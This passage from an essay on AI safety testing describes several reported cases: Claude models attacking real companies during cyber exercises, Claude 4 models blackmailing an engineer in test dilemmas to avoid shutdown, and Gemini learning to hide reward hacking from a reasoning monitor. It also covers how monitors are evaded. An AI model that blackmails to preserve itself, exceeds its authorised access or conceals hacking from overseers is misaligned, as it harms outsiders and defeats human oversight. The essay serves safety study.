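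In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It later found biased reasoning and recklessness, partly by replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that it lacked permission.

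Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done, and did not consider this a new kind of misalignment.

A hazard analysis of the exercises could have included the questions below. They were chosen in hindsight, and the right questions are easy to pick once you know what went wrong.

| Method | Question | What the answer could have revealed |
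|---|---|---|
| FMEA | What happens if the barrier to the internet fails? | Attacks reach real organisations, from models running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards |
| HAZOP, "more" | What if the model can reach more systems than intended? | The instructions set no limit on what it may attack |
| HAZOP, "other than" | What if it attacks something other than the intended target? | A real company might have the same name as the fictional one |
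| STPA, starting the exercise | When would it be unsafe to start? | When the network is open, so someone must check it first |
| STPA, ending the exercise | What if nobody ends it, or the model can't? | A model that wants to stop may carry on, as happened in one incident |

An analyst who did this work before the incidents would have had to consider these questions among dozens of others, such as those about scoring errors, leaked answers and crashed machines. The analyst might have written "no internet access" beside the question about the barrier and moved on, because everyone believed it. The question would have helped only if somebody had tried to reach an outside address from inside the exercise. A fairer test of the methods would be to give the original design to several teams who had never heard of the incidents and count how many asked for that check.

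Still, the question about the barrier has an important advantage over most tests of the model, because an analyst could ask it without predicting that Claude would explain away evidence that its surroundings were real. A closed network would have protected outsiders whatever the model's reasons for attacking, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

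A closed network would have prevented the accident but left the models' behaviour undiscovered, at least for a while, because Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed that it could be this severe. When Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Analysts use STPA to look for weaknesses like this one, where the monitor relies on feedback from the model it is supposed to control, just as the shop's reviewer relied on tests that the agent could edit.

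A broad search became useful once Anthropic had a specific question about network access, because nobody could have read hundreds of millions of transcripts looking for anything odd. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and left out the set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

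Checking the barrier would not have prevented every incident of this type. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. The network was working as intended, so the useful questions would have been which systems the model was allowed to access and what would stop it from accessing others.

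## How automated search can make unanticipated failures harder to find

Testing and analysis make a system safer only if the developer acts on the results, by repairing failures, changing the model's training or deciding whether to release it. Each of these actions can make the remaining failures harder to find, and automated search gives developers far more results to act on.

### What a tenfold improvement can hide

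Suppose automated testing has found 100 failure modes in a chatbot, each of which occurs once in 100,000 uses. The chatbot also has 20 equally common failure modes that nobody has anticipated. The developer's tests cover only the known ones, so they show a failure rate of 100 / 100,000, or 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.12%.

The developer then repairs 90 of the known failure modes. The measured rate falls tenfold, to 0.01%, but the unanticipated failures are as common as before.

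| | Known failures | Unanticipated failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs, in 100 million uses | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| After the repairs, in 100 million uses | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| After the repairs, in 1 billion uses | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |

The repairs are worth making, because users now see a quarter as many failures. But the measured rate, which used to be five sixths of the true rate, is now only a third of it. The last row shows what happens if the developer allows ten times as much use because the measured rate fell tenfold. The number of known failures returns to its original level, while the total rises to two and a half times its original level.

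Nothing in this example makes an unanticipated failure harder to trigger. The repairs could even help a tester whose judge can recognise failures outside the known list, because they raise the share of failures in real use that are unanticipated from one in six to two in three. The problem is worse when a repair changes the test results without removing the fault.

### Repairs that cure the test and not the fault

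Farmers who keep using one pesticide are eventually left with the insects it doesn't kill. Boris Beizer applied this idea to software in the 1990 edition of a testing textbook and called it the "pesticide paradox". He argues that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't deal with. textarcana reproduced the passage in *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (2011).

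The paradox is less serious than it sounds, since the leftover bugs were there all along and don't multiply. Beizer's more troubling point is that test suites become less effective because programmers learn from the results and make fewer of the mistakes that the tests catch. The better the feedback, the faster this happens. Beizer describes a company that is sure it has tested a release better than any before it, and then sees it fail worse than any earlier one.

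A programmer who learns from a bug may avoid a whole family of similar mistakes. AI developers often fix a failure by training the model on examples of good behaviour, from which the model may learn a much narrower lesson.

Anthropic had this problem when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes threatened an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix this. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, then gave copies of the model different extra training.

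| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two repairs do equally well on this test. In separate automated audits, however, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model that had learned to give advice had the best overall score.

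Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

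The original rate of 22% was a useful warning, and narrow training removes it while leaving much of the problem in place. Kutasov and colleagues consider such repairs risky for this reason, although they think it sensible to train directly against a narrow fault such as a specific jailbreak.

In the example of the 100 known failure modes, suppose 45 of the 90 repairs are narrow and work only on the wording in the developer's tests. The measured rate still falls to 0.01%, but in real use 55 of the known failure modes remain, along with the 20 unanticipated ones. The true rate is therefore 0.075%, seven and a half times the measured rate.

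A developer can avoid much of this by finding the cause of a failure before choosing a repair. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it was ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and let it act. When they added tool descriptions to existing chat exercises, the model improved somewhat faster on the test, even though the tools were no use for those exercises. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

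The quality of the examples mattered as well as their subject. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

Claude wrote both the narrow and the broad examples, so automation doesn't explain why the narrow repair failed. But automation did make that repair tempting, because a developer whose model fails one test can now quickly generate ten thousand similar ones.

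Developers can detect narrow repairs with tests held out of training. These tests also become less reliable as developers reuse them to choose between repairs, though more slowly than tests used in training. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs that all do nothing and checks each with 100 runs of a test on which the model misbehaves 22% of the time. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically appear to lower that rate to about 14%. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training data on the same test, so the separate audits are important evidence that the improvement was real. If they had also used audit scores to choose between repairs, they would have needed a third set of tests.

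It also helps to use a different generator for the check than for the search. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by its attacker model, GPT-Red. If GPT-Red then rarely succeeds against GPT-5.6, that mainly shows that the training worked against GPT-Red's style of attack. A different attacker model, or a person, would provide better evidence about attacks GPT-Red never tries.

### Training away the visible signs

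Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use automated judges to read it. This is especially useful for finding unanticipated failures, because the reasoning may mention a plan that no test was designed to detect. In Anthropic's blind test, one saboteur could be identified only from its reasoning.

A developer with such a judge may be tempted to train the model to avoid whatever the judge flags. The model can then learn to stop mentioning the behaviour while continuing to do it. This happened by accident at Google, as Dragan and Popa describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). In one training run, Google penalised the model for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as its developers intended), and the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

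Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

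This could mislead a tester. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, and the number then rose by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that the reasoning mentions | 888 | about 800 |
| Silent shortcuts | 112 | about 460 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

The model would be taking a quarter more shortcuts, and the number of silent ones would have quadrupled. Yet a tester who relied on the reasoning would see a modest improvement, and a tester who counted suspicious words would see a large improvement.

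In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. But this was one small run, which Google analysed afterwards and had not designed as an experiment.

Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, which is sensible but may not be enough. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rewarded three models for the wrong behaviour without scoring their reasoning. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across three tasks, a judge that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average.

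The researchers chose these flawed rewards on purpose, and the models were less capable than the best commercial ones, so the figure could be quite different elsewhere. But nobody can check every training task perfectly, so a reward may have a flaw that no tester has thought of, and the model's reasoning may give no hint of it.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance:

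1. They collected answers from throughout training, some with high rewards and some with low ones.
2. A language model read these and proposed descriptions of what the reward seemed to favour.
3. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model earn the reward.
4. They added that description to the model's instructions during training.

The models then often stated what they were doing, as in "We need to produce buggy solution". Two measures of how much their reasoning revealed rose by 24 and 42 percentage points on average. The remedy makes the hacking easier to detect but doesn't stop it, so the developer still has to correct the reward.

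*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites experiments that penalized models during training, using monitors that read their internal activity. Some models became honest and others learned to evade the monitor, depending on how good the monitor was, how strong the penalty was, and how far the training let the model drift from its original behaviour. The monitor's score can fall in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

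A second judge that never influences training could provide that evidence. It should look at the model's actions as well as its reasoning, although actions can be hard to interpret, as they were when agents copied repairs from a project's history. A model might also control what it writes even without any penalty. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for that ability didn't exist yet.

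### Unearned confidence and displaced effort

A million tests that find no failures sound reassuring even if most of them are nearly identical. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues warned of "security theater" after examining six publicly reported red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They argued that public discussion of red-teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, so outsiders often couldn't tell what the testers had found, let alone what they had skipped.

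People in the field have since expressed similar doubts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red-teaming works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and is only a small part of what developers need.

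None of this work establishes whether more clean tests make a company more likely to release a system or to stop looking for faults, so false confidence is a plausible risk of unknown size. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is a single case and can't settle the question. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving experienced reviewers the same evidence about a model and telling half of them about another million clean tests from the same generator. They could then compare how many reviewers in each group would release the model, and what the others would want to check first.

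A clearer risk is that automated search could displace slower work. In the earlier example, reading the flags from a million conversations took about 84 hours. That is more than a full working week for two people, who would have no time left for long, open-ended conversations like those in which OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off.

The closest available measurement comes from AI auditors. AuditBench agents given Petri's results questioned the target much less than agents with only chat, and found the hidden behaviour slightly less often. People might react differently, but a broad search can evidently make an investigator less successful on average, even when the investigator spends no effort running it.

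Automation can also free people for slower work, as a fuzzer could have done for the bug hunters who kept working by hand. Its effect therefore depends on how the developer uses the time saved. A simple safeguard is to reserve some hours for open-ended inquiry before the sweep begins, so that reviewing a long list of flags doesn't use them up.

Independent testers partly address both problems. They have less reason to want a good result, and they may think of situations that the developer's staff would not. But an outside team that uses the same generator and the same list of harms will mostly repeat the developer's search, so its methods need to be independent too.

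Developers can also report what they did not test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing and on the key assumptions in its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for red-teaming reports that go further in some ways, covering possible blind spots in the testing team, the time and computing power available, and how the developer will check that a repair works.

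A report can describe the limits of the search, even though it can't list failures that nobody has imagined. For example, if the longest test conversation had 30 turns, a customer who plans to run an agent for a week should know that.
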